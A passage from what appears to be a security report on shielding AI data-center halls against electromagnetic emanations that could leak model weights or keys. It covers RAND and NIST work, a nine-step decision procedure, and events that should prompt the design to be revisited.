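The second question could decide the cost. If the task force accepts a lower rating for racks inside a shielded hall, an operator could meet the standard with two moderate shields. If it insists on the full rating, rack makers will first have to solve the problem of openings for power, cooling and fibre.

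### What RAND and NIST add

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a kind of SL5 site that operators could build now with proven technology, if they accept severe limits. These sites run only finished models and have fixed software, few outside connections and restricted physical access. Data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, separate their parts. RAND recommends these sites for national security, emergency response and trial projects, and accepts that they won't suit most other uses.

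The published summary doesn't mention emanations, but the design affects both the risk from them and the cost of shielding. Fixed software makes it harder for an attacker to run code that deliberately transmits data. It does nothing against passive listening, and may help an eavesdropper by making the machines' behavior more regular. A purpose-built site for a few users could also be much smaller than the hall in the example. A 40 by 25 by 5 metre hall has 2,650 square metres of surface, and a foil shield for it would cost about $1.7 million at the same updated price. For such a site, shielding the whole hall is probably simpler than defending a split between shielded key-management rooms and an unshielded hall.

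NIST's draft analysis of AI data centers, by Guo and Tomlinson, gives no guidance on emanations or shielding. They mention side channels only as a risk between customers who share hardware, in virtual environments, and in the small management controllers on server boards. They suggest limiting how fast data enters and leaves some high-security sites, but this applies to network gateways. Because they leave the building, power and cooling to a separate effort, the draft is not evidence for or against the split.

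That separate effort matters more here because any resulting guidance could give private operators an official benchmark for the hall, which they lack today. Staff from the US military's supercomputing program chaired a session on facility construction, power and physical security at NIST's July workshop.

### A decision procedure

An older US military control, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *ECTC 1*, lists four factors for choosing TEMPEST measures: how close the threat is, how much information the site processes, how sensitive that information is, and how well the operator controls the site. The procedure below applies these factors to an AI hall.

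1. Choose the attacker. Continue only if the site has to withstand states.
2. Trace the keys. If only a few machines in the hall receive a long-lived data key, move them into the enclave. If many do, shield the hall to 100 dB.
3. Set the leakage target. Base it on the smallest secret that the hall must protect, and use 3 kbit/s only if that is a large model.
4. Find the nearest place for a receiver. Include the floors above and below in a shared building, public roads, and every point where a cable or pipe leaves the operator's control.
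5. Measure the site. Run deliberately noisy code on a test server, then record its radio signal up close and its signal on the power line. Measure how much the walls weaken signals at the equipment's own clock frequencies.
6. Calculate the remaining attenuation. Use the largest number of machines that an attacker could plausibly control, and allow for a good antenna.
7. Choose the design. If distance and the existing walls are enough, shielding the hall isn't necessary. If they fall short and only a few racks hold protected secrets, shield those racks. If most racks hold them, shield the hall.
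8. Deal with the power line separately. No wall improves it, so the operator needs filters, load smoothing or added noise whichever design comes out of the previous step.
9. Price the finished work, including delay, and get the same independent approval as for the enclave.

For a new site that expects attacks by states, this procedure will usually lead to a hall with at least 50 dB of shielding in addition to a 100 dB enclave. The shield costs around 1 percent as much as the equipment, and leaving it out means relying on measurements that nobody has yet published for a working AI hall. For a hall that is already running, distance, hygiene and a few shielded racks are more practical, because emptying the building to install a shield could cost more than the shield itself.

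An operator who can't decide before construction whether to shield the hall can keep the option open by laying steel sheets under its 20,000 square metre floor. This would cost roughly $4 million to $13 million at the updated prices, depending on how much of the work the main contractor does anyway. Workers could add shielding to the walls and ceiling later with less disruption. The designer should also bring cables and pipes into the hall at a few fixed points, leave room there for filters, and make sure rack bolts don't pierce the floor shield.

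### When to reopen the choice

The calculation depends on the machines, the neighbors and the secrets in the hall, all of which can change within a year or two.

| Event | Why it matters | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers demonstrate a faster covert channel on a real AI rack, or recover weights from a server-class chip at a distance | The assumed signal strength may be too low | Repeat steps 5 to 7 |
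| Someone shows that a large model still works at well under 1 bit per weight | The leakage target falls | Repeat steps 3 and 6 |
| The operator installs a new generation of racks | Clock frequencies, power and openings change | Measure the new machines before moving protected models onto them |
| The hall starts to run customers' adapters or confidential prompts | The secrets are much smaller than a large model | Set a new target, and consider shielding some racks |
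| A software change sends data keys to hosts in the hall | The split no longer protects those keys | Stop the change, or shield the hosts |
| A neighbor moves in, or the operator sells or leases land | A listener can get closer | Recalculate the loss from distance |
| Inspectors find a hidden device or malicious code in the hall | The attacker is already using a route that the design was meant to block | Stop protected work, replace exposed keys and review the whole design |
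| The SL5 Task Force settles its questions on zones and racks, or NIST publishes guidance on buildings | Customers and regulators may expect the new standard | Compare the site with it before the next construction phase |

Government policy may change too. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service briefed US Senator Ron Wyden on the subject in *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026). If the government gave private laboratories access to its emission limits or reviewers, operators could replace many of the assumptions in step 6 with tested figures.

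Other teams will hear about some of these events before the security team does. The property department knows when a neighboring building changes hands, and the hardware team knows when new racks are coming. Before signing a contract, both should have to notify whoever approved the design.
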